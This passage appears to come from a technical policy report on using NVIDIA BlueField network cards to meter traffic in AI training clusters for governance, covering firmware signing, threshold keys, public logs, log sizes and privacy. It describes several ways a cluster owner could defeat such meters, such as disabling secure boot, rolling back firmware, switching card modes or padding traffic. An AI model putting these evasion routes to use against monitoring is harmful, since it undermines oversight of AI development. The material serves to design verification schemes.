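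NVIDIA has less control once this chain reaches the operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)*, the card comes with certificates from NVIDIA and Microsoft and by default rejects start-up software that neither company has approved. But the owner can add its own certificate and sign a different operating system, or turn the check off in a start-up menu. The menu's default password is "bluefield". NVIDIA's *Release Notes Change Log History* lists a later feature that lets administrators change all these settings remotely on many cards at once.

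A valid signature usually stays valid, so an owner might reinstall an old version with a known flaw and use the flaw to falsify byte counts. NVIDIA's documentation for its automotive chips describes the usual defence, in which burned fuses record the oldest version the chip will start. For example, if version 4 fixes a serious flaw, the manufacturer can have the chip burn a fourth fuse, which permanently blocks version 3. BlueField has counters for the same purpose, though they may work differently. One BlueField update also revoked old certificates, so the card could no longer start older operating system images.

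This protection has a drawback for the verifier. If version 4 turns out to miscount traffic, nobody can go back to version 3, so the meter stays wrong until version 5 is ready.

NVIDIA decides which low-level firmware a card will accept, and the owner chooses which of those versions to install and when. In NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for a security-monitoring service, for example, the administrator puts the web address of a software image in a configuration file. Three settings in another file make the card update its boot firmware, operating system and network firmware.

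Version 4.16.0 of NVIDIA's BlueField software adds a way to prepare updates while services keep running and activate them at the next restart, according to *Changes and New Features*. This makes patching less disruptive, but an owner in the middle of a 100-day training run could leave a fix inactive for weeks. Such delays matter because DPU firmware has had security flaws. In one case, according to NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes In This Version*, a BlueField security component had only a development signature meant for testing.

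### Who can switch a card's mode

The owner can also stop a meter without replacing any software by switching the card to NIC mode, which turns off the Arm cores that any metering program needs. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the network, and the server has no network access at start-up until software on those cores has loaded its first rules. But the server's administrator is still trusted and can update the card's firmware or change its mode. Zero-trust mode is a stricter version of DPU mode that can stop the server from installing firmware, reading the card's hardware counters or taking control of its port. Administrators choose these restrictions individually, so a verifier would need to know which ones are active.

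NVIDIA documents who can switch between these modes:

| Where the command comes from | Between DPU and NIC mode | Into or out of zero-trust mode |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operating system or start-up menu | Yes, unless the owner locks it | No |
| The card's operating system | Only from DPU to NIC mode | Yes |
| The card's start-up menu | Yes | No |
| The card's management controller | Yes | Yes, though not by default |
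| The server's management controller | Yes | No |

To switch from zero-trust mode to NIC mode, the owner must enter a command on the card, reset the system, select NIC mode and restart again. A verifier who expected regular signed reports couldn't prevent the switch but would notice the interruption. Version 4.16.0 also adds a separate attestation measurement for NIC mode, which could help show what had happened.

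The owner has the same freedom with network policy. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) describes four servers in two isolated networks, called red and blue. Administrators turn on zero-trust mode with one line in a configuration file, define the two networks, and test that red servers can't reach blue ones. This is very close to the separation a verifier might want between two groups of AI servers, but the administrators who set it up can also remove it.

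### Red Hat's operating system on an NVIDIA card

Owners can already install another company's operating system on these cards. *Run Red Hat Enterprise Linux CoreOS on NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* (Tsoiref, 12 November 2026) describes a way to run Red Hat's system on BlueField-3 as part of an OpenShift cluster.

Red Hat's product manual, *NVIDIA DPF Operator*, describes how an owner sets up BlueField-3 cards. The owner's management software detects a server with a card and installs an image that contains Red Hat's operating system and NVIDIA's drivers. The card then sends a request to join a second cluster made up only of cards. The owner's administrators approve the request, and the management software installs the networking services. The administrators need full rights over their own cluster, but none of these steps requires permission from NVIDIA or a regulator.

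NVIDIA made Red Hat's image easier to install. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for version 4.15.0 lists support for an NVIDIA signature on the image, which lets the card start it with secure boot on. If NVIDIA had refused to sign the image, owners could have used their own certificates or turned secure boot off.

The installation described in the manual would be a poor basis for governance because administrators manage the card through the server, which is assumed to be trustworthy, and leave the card's separate management port unused. The manual lists no support for exporting traffic records through NetFlow or IPFIX, two common standards, so a regulator who wanted records in those formats would need additional software.

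It is unclear how many owners use Red Hat's system on these cards. Red Hat has announced general availability, but in the manual it still calls the software a preview and advises against using it in production. The manual is therefore better evidence of what owners can do than of common practice.

### What happens if one party holds the keys

A governance scheme could bind the owner only by giving someone else power over the operating system and the policy. A researcher might discover that software on a server can reset the card's byte counters, in which case the cards would need an urgent fix.

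If NVIDIA alone signed the software and policies, it could release a fix as soon as its engineers had tested it. But anyone who stole NVIDIA's key could sign a false meter that every customer's cards would accept. The US government could also order NVIDIA to sign a version that spied on foreign clusters, or to withhold fixes from them. A state in a dispute with Washington would have no say over the software in its own data centres, and foreign buyers already fear this kind of remote control.

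If the owner alone signed, as is possible on BlueField today, it could install a fix without anyone's approval. A stolen key would endanger only that owner's cards. An order to NVIDIA couldn't change the policy directly, although NVIDIA could still alter the firmware underneath. In a dispute, the owner would probably follow its own government. But this arrangement can't bind the owner, which could install an operating system without a meter at any time.

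A regulator with sole control could bind the owner, as long as the card rejected everything the regulator hadn't signed. But security fixes would have to wait for the regulator's approval, and until then the owner would have to use vulnerable cards or stop work. A thief with the regulator's key could block traffic in every regulated cluster at once. An order to NVIDIA to change the firmware would be less dangerous, because the regulator could refuse to sign a suspicious version. But the regulator answers to a government, which could use the key against foreign clusters in a dispute. Sole control therefore makes more sense within one country, where the owner can challenge the regulator in court, than between rival states.

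### Requiring several signatures

Now suppose five organisations hold keys: NVIDIA, the cluster's owner, one regulator from each of two rival states, and an independent laboratory. If all five have to sign, a thief with one key can't authorise firmware. An order to NVIDIA also fails if another signer examines the code and refuses to sign. But the urgent fix has to wait for the slowest signer, and in a dispute either state can block it. The owner can also veto any new restriction. If one organisation loses its key, nobody can update the cards again unless the scheme has a recovery method.

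Threshold signing avoids some of these problems by requiring only a certain number of the signers. It relies on splitting a secret into shares. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person the line's height at one point. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can draw the line and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

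Real systems use very large numbers, and curves instead of lines when more than two parties must sign. The parties also never need to assemble the whole key. Each uses its share to make a partial signature, and a computer combines enough of these into one ordinary signature.

A card can check that signature in the same way as one made by a single party. BlueField accepts RSA and ECDSA keys for signing its operating system, and both have threshold versions. The five organisations could therefore put a joint key on cards already in use. The key alone wouldn't bind the owner, who could still turn off the check.

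The threshold has to account for which signers might act together. If NVIDIA, the owner and one regulator are all in the United States, the US government might be able to compel all three. It could then approve any software it wanted for that cluster if the threshold were three. A threshold of four would mean it also needed a signature from the other state's regulator or the laboratory.

A threshold of four also helps with urgent fixes. If each organisation independently has a 95% chance of approving a good fix within a day, the chance that all five approve it in that time is about 77%, but the chance that at least four do is about 98%. Updates could also continue if one key were lost, and a thief would have to steal four keys.

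A dispute between states would still be difficult, because the organisations' refusals would no longer be independent. The US government could block every update by persuading two of the three American organisations to refuse. The cards could keep running the last approved version, but the flaw in the byte counters would remain, so the verifier would have to rely more on the switches' counters until the states agreed on a fix.

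Letting fewer organisations approve emergency fixes is risky, because the card can't distinguish a version that fixes a flaw from one that secretly disables the meter. One solution is to keep the metering program separate from the rest of the operating system and always require four signatures to change it. This works only if the rest of the software can't alter the counts. Another is to make an emergency version expire after a week unless four organisations approve it, but then the card needs a clock that the owner can't change.

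Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They advise that several parties approve any enforcement action. On a network card, this should apply to policies as well as software, because a policy that cuts a server's traffic allowance to zero can stop a training run without changing any code. The parties would not have to approve each block separately if the card were applying a traffic budget they had already signed.

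### Public logs of firmware versions

Even if several parties must sign the firmware, they could secretly approve a special version for one target. A public log containing a hash of every approved version makes this harder to hide. Anyone can add an entry, but changing or removing one would be noticed. Each card refuses firmware that comes without proof that its hash is in the log.

Suppose the log contains four software versions with hashes A, B, C and D. The operator hashes A and B together to get E, then hashes C and D together to get F. Hashing E and F together gives G, a short summary of the whole log. To prove that the third version is in the log, the operator sends D and E to the card. The card hashes the software to get C, hashes C and D together to get F, then hashes E and F together. If the result is G, the third version is in the log. For a log of about a million versions, each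 proof would need only 20 hashes.

If someone later replaced the second version, B, E and G would change, and anyone who had saved the old G would notice. A dishonest operator could show one list to the public and another to a particular card, so several independent organisations would need to compare the summaries and sign the one they had all seen. The card would then accept only a summary with enough of these signatures.

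Web browsers such as Chrome already use public logs to help expose false website certificates. A similar log for network cards could reveal that a thief with four keys had signed an unexpected firmware version, but not what that version did. Experts would still have to match the software to its source code, which the British inspectors couldn't do for much of Huawei's equipment.

The log would also help with attestation. When a card reports its firmware hash, the verifier could check it against the public log as well as NVIDIA's reference values. If NVIDIA gave one customer a special version, its hash wouldn't be in the log.

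### What could bind an owner

For an agreement between states, the most promising arrangement is to require a threshold number of parties to approve changes, so that neither the owner nor any one government can approve them alone. A single regulator could be enough within one country. Either arrangement would work only if the owner couldn't turn off the signature check, which BlueField currently allows.

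NVIDIA would therefore have to make firmware that always required the group's signature on the operating system, the metering program and the policy. The firmware would also have to require the group's approval before a card could leave zero-trust mode. NVIDIA could probably provide this as an update for existing cards, because it signs the firmware that performs the check. Attestation could show whether an owner had installed the update, and rollback protection could stop the owner from going back to older firmware later.

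Version 4.15.0 already lets BlueField-3 delay a server's start until the card's important services are working. A governance scheme could use this feature to keep the server off until the meter was running and had loaded a valid policy. The group would have to control this setting, since an owner who controlled it could remove the meter from the list of required services.

Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's key could still sign low-level firmware that ignored the group's signature. The public log might expose such firmware but wouldn't prevent it from running. A future card could require both NVIDIA's signature and the group's from the moment it started, with hashes of both public keys in its fuses.

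Rival states would also need evidence that the chip matches the published design, since a hidden circuit could bypass every signature check. Baker and colleagues list verifying this match as an open research problem. Inspectors would compare a scan of the chip's layout with the design code. Baker and colleagues also call for well-tested open designs for secure boot and tamper protection, although they are writing about AI chips.

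The signing organisations would need staff who could review an urgent fix at any hour, secure places to keep their key shares, and agreed rules for replacing a lost share. They could practise on a small cluster before any treaty took effect. In one exercise, they would have a day to approve a genuine fix while one organisation was unavailable and another tried to substitute a version with a false meter. Meanwhile, the owner's engineers would try to start an unsigned operating system, reinstall an old version and switch the cards to NIC mode.

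## What a card's log would tell a verifier, and what it would leak

Once the parties agree on who controls a card's metering program, they have to decide what the card should record. A more detailed log gives the verifier better evidence but exposes more of the owner's business. The card could record total traffic per period, details of each connection, or hashes of sampled contents.

### How large each log would be

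These estimates are for a cluster busy with training, made up of 1,000 servers with eight 400 Gb/s cards each. Two of the inputs come from *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how Alibaba finds network faults in its training cloud. In its example of a 512-GPU job, each card exchanges data with only nine others, and a training step typically takes about 30 seconds.

To report totals, each card would list the bytes it exchanged with each of its nine peers. An entry needs about 32 bytes for the peer's identity, the bytes sent, the bytes received and the time. The 8,000 cards would write 72,000 entries per report, or 2.3 megabytes. Hourly reports, with 100 bytes per card for a signature and serial number, would come to about 75 megabytes a day. Totals for every second would take about 200 gigabytes a day.

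An RDMA connection can stay open for a whole job, so one record per connection would show very little. A more useful record covers a single burst of data and gives its start time, duration, source, destination and size. If each card sends ten bursts to each peer per step, the cluster would produce 720,000 records per step, or 2.1 billion per day at 2,880 steps per day. At 64 bytes per record, that is 133 gigabytes per day.

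Suppose the cards log hashes for 0.01% of the traffic, the sampling rate Cankaya suggests for taps on internal links. At full speed the cards send 400 terabytes per second, so the sample is 40 gigabytes, or 9.8 million large packets, per second. With one 32-byte hash per packet, the log would grow by 27 terabytes per day. If the verifier also needs the packet headers, Cankaya estimates that storage roughly triples.

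Because exact replay is difficult, someone also has to keep the sampled data, up to 3.5 petabytes per day. At the hard-drive prices in the earlier estimate for network taps, storing a day's samples would cost about €60,000, although the owner could delete them after the check. Real links are often idle between bursts, so the actual figures would be lower.

| Log | Volume per day | What a verifier could check |
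|---|---|---|
| Hourly totals | 75 megabytes | Traffic limits, and which machines exchange data |
| Totals every second | 200 gigabytes | The above, plus the rhythm of training |
| Records of each burst | 133 gigabytes | Separate jobs, their layout and the length of each step |
| Hashes of 0.01% of packets | 27 to 81 terabytes | Whether sampled data match the declared computation |

### What researchers have inferred from traffic

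The strongest results come from records of individual bursts. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used records from the switches of a production training platform to work out what its customers' jobs were doing. Their software works in four steps:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. The merging is necessary because the switches can't see traffic inside a server.
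2. It uses the longer gaps between bursts to separate one training step from the next.
3. It compares the sizes of the bursts. In pipeline parallelism, where GPUs hold different layers of a model, they send each other blocks of equal size. Gradient exchanges produce bursts of several sizes.
4. It marks the end of each gradient exchange as the end of a training step.

From one minute of records, the software found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the users confirmed the result. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified the type of parallelism behind every pair of communicating GPUs. In another 1,024-GPU job, it reconstructed the timing to within 0.3%. But these were all training jobs, so the study doesn't show that the method can tell training from inference. Nobody was trying to disguise the traffic either.

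Totals can reveal a job's layout too, if the card records them often enough. Alibaba's system reads each card's throughput once per second and groups cards with similar traffic patterns, because cards in the same position in different copies of a model send data at the same times. If 512 cards fall into 64 groups of eight, the job probably has eight copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs. The 98.2% precision that Liu and colleagues report is for detecting network failures, not for inferring the layout.

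Coarser readings lose much of this detail. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a computing cluster for developing language models, used readings from every 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. The switch counters also couldn't separate one job's traffic from that of a six-server job running alongside it. Counters on the cards would separate the two as long as each server ran only one job.

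Evidence on telling training from inference by network traffic alone is much thinner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server experiment found a large difference in volume but didn't test a classifier. The best accuracy figures come from measurements of the GPUs themselves:

- **Built-in sensors.** Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings per second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When an evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught 43 to 87% of attacks of a type it hadn't seen before.
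- **Electric current.** Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current for five seconds at a time with an external probe. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier hadn't seen. After they trained a detector on some evasion methods, it caught at least 99% of training disguised by three of four new methods.

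Neither study used traffic between servers, so we can't assume a network log would match their accuracy. Ansari also warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they grow more alike.

### Bytes moved are not operations computed

A byte count can't show how much computation a training run used. In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange gradients once per step, no matter how much text each copy processed in that step. A run can therefore do far more computation without sending more data.

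Suppose two runs each train 20 copies of a 72-billion-parameter model, with each copy in its own rack. In one run, each copy has 18 GPUs and processes 500,000 tokens per step. In the other, each copy has 72 GPUs and processes 2 million tokens in the same time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a copy performs 2.2 × 10^17 operations per step in the smaller run and 8.6 × 10^17 in the larger one. But in both runs, each copy sends about 274 gigabytes per step to the other racks. The extra GPUs communicate over links inside the rack, which bypass the cards.

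Checking a cap on operations therefore requires other evidence, such as the number of chips and their power use. Power use tracks computation more closely than traffic does. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because calculating the gradients takes twice as much work as running the model.

### What the owner would give away

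The same inferences that help a verifier could also help a competitor. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, customers hadn't told the platform how they had set up their jobs, but the platform reconstructed much of the setup from a minute of traffic records. A competitor with the log could learn how many GPUs a company uses for one model, how it divides the model among them, and how long each step takes.

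The log could also reveal the model's size. If 20 copies of the model each send 274 gigabytes per step, and the competitor guesses that each number sent takes two bytes, the formula for ordinary training gives 72 billion parameters. Compression would make this estimate too low. There appear to be no published tests of how accurate such estimates are in a data centre.

Experiments with much smaller models show that traffic can reveal a model's architecture even when the contents are encrypted. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used packet sizes and timing to distinguish two older types of neural network, convolutional and recurrent. Their best classifier got all 23 test recordings right, and two others made one mistake each. The experiment ran on a single PC.

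A follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), used three different devices on a Wi-Fi network. It reports that the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was over 98% when the classifier knew all the possible model types and up to 91% when the test included unfamiliar types. It also shows that an attacker who knows the model type can choose how to slow the network so that training takes longer. These results are a warning about encrypted traffic in general, but they don't show that anyone could distinguish two large language models with similar designs.

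The owner's schedule may be the easiest secret to learn from a log. If regular bursts of traffic stop after 100 days and the owner then copies a large file to thousands of servers, a new model is probably about to launch. Even hourly traffic totals would show this pattern. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies may worry about trade secrets, and they call for rules on who can access the information and act on it.

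### Ways to reveal less

The simplest protection is to report less often. Hourly totals hide the length of each step and most of the job's layout, but are still enough to enforce an hourly traffic budget. They also make training harder to recognise, so they are better suited to an agreement that limits traffic than to one that depends on identifying each job.

A hash chain lets a verifier detect later changes to the log. Each report includes a hash of the previous one, so if the owner deletes report 2 or changes a number in it, the hash in report 3 no longer matches. The owner could still delete the newest reports, or use a stolen signing key to write a new chain, unless the verifier already has a recent hash. If all 8,000 cards sent their latest hash every five minutes, that would add only about 74 megabytes per day. Each report should also contain a secret random number, so that a verifier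 can't guess the byte counts from the hash.

Keyed hashes can also prove which device made a record. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* explains that if only the verifier's device holds the key, a valid hash must have come from that device. If the key is on the owner's card instead, the proof holds only if the owner can't extract the key.

With a hash chain in place, the owner could keep the detailed records and disclose only those the verifier picks at random. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96% chance of finding a false one, as in the earlier example of random checks. Those 3,200 would be fewer than two in every million of the day's 2.1 billion records. The verifier would compare each disclosed record with the one from the card at the other end. But a sample can't prove a total, and it can't include a transfer that neither card recorded.

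For a more complete check, the owner could take the whole log to a sealed facility, where software that both sides had agreed on would answer one question, such as whether more than 200 servers had trained a model together. This would be much easier than repeating part of a training run, because an ordinary server without AI chips can store and analyse 133 gigabytes per day. The facility would still need computers that both sides trust. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use, concludes that the main constraint in all of its scenarios is the need to turn verification tools into finished products.

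With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier could check some facts without a facility. Suppose three cards sign reports of 5, 7 and 6 terabytes, and the limit is 20. The owner's computer generates a proof that it has a validly signed report from each listed card and that the total is below 20. The verifier checks the proof without learning the three numbers or their total of 18. The proof has to specify every card and the exact period, or the owner could leave out a busy card or reuse reports from a quiet day.

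*Emission Impossible* (2025) proposes the same kind of proof for data centres' carbon emissions, based on signed power readings. Its simplified example omits the start and end times that a real report would need. For network logs, *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes proofs that run on ordinary computers, to avoid relying on protected areas inside processors. The paper describes these areas as complicated to deploy and hard to scale up. Nobody appears to have tested such proofs on the logs of a large training cluster.

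| Protection | What the verifier learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly totals | Traffic between each pair of cards | Possible on today's cards |
| Hash chain | Whether anyone has changed or deleted reports | Possible in ordinary software on the card |
| Random disclosure | A tiny share of the detailed records | Possible with today's cards, but needs agreed procedures |
| Sealed facility | The answer to an agreed question | Still needs computers that both sides trust |
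| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a total is below the limit | Research; the owner's servers would do the work, not the card |

Cards like BlueField-3 have the counters and processors needed for a complete governance log with these protections, but no vendor appears to sell one.

### What encryption hides

What the card can read depends on where the data is encrypted. If the card does the encryption, for example with IPsec, it can read everything beforehand. Switches and taps further along receive only encrypted contents, but can still record the cards' addresses, the packet sizes and the timing.

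If the GPU or the server's software encrypts the data before it reaches the card, the card can't read the contents. It has to read the RDMA headers to know where in memory the data should go, so it can still count bytes and record connections. Hashes become harder to use because they cover encrypted data. A verifier can match a hash to a declared computation only if the owner provides both the original data and the key.

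Cankaya explains that the server usually holds these keys, so the owner can save them for a later check. But the keys may instead be inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the operator can't read. If that environment deletes them after each session, the recorded traffic may be impossible to decrypt. As of April 2026, Cankaya considered encrypted internal traffic the exception in frontier AI clusters, but expected NVIDIA's products to make it more common.

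To hide traffic patterns as well, the owner would have to send dummy data so that the links always looked equally busy. An owner might do this to protect trade secrets or to conceal a training run. Under a traffic budget, the dummy data would count towards the limit, which makes this tactic much less useful.

### How much depends on the card

These protections begin only after the card has counted the traffic. If the card's software records 14 gigabytes when 20 passed through, a hash chain preserves the wrong number, and the owner can build a valid zero-knowledge proof from it. Similarly, Rahman and Tajdari say their GPU readings are useful only if the owner can't alter them at the source, replace them on the way to the verifier, or change the monitoring software.

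Totals require the most trust in the card, because an owner who controls the cards at both ends can make their numbers match. Detailed records are harder to fake, since billions of entries have to agree with each other and with the switches' counters. But if the owner also controlled the switches, software could generate convincing records.

Hashes of packet contents are the hardest log entries to fake, because the owner must later produce data that match both the hash and the result of rerunning the computation. A dishonest card could still sample only packets from permitted jobs. The verifier could make this harder by supplying the random numbers that select the packets and by checking a few links with its own taps.

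If a cooperative cloud company runs the cards and the regulator is checking a tenant, hourly totals in a hash chain may be enough. If the owner controls the cards, the log is only a detailed declaration of what the cluster did. It still has some value, because the owner can't quietly revise it later, and the verifier can compare each entry with readings from switches, taps and power meters that the owner doesn't control.
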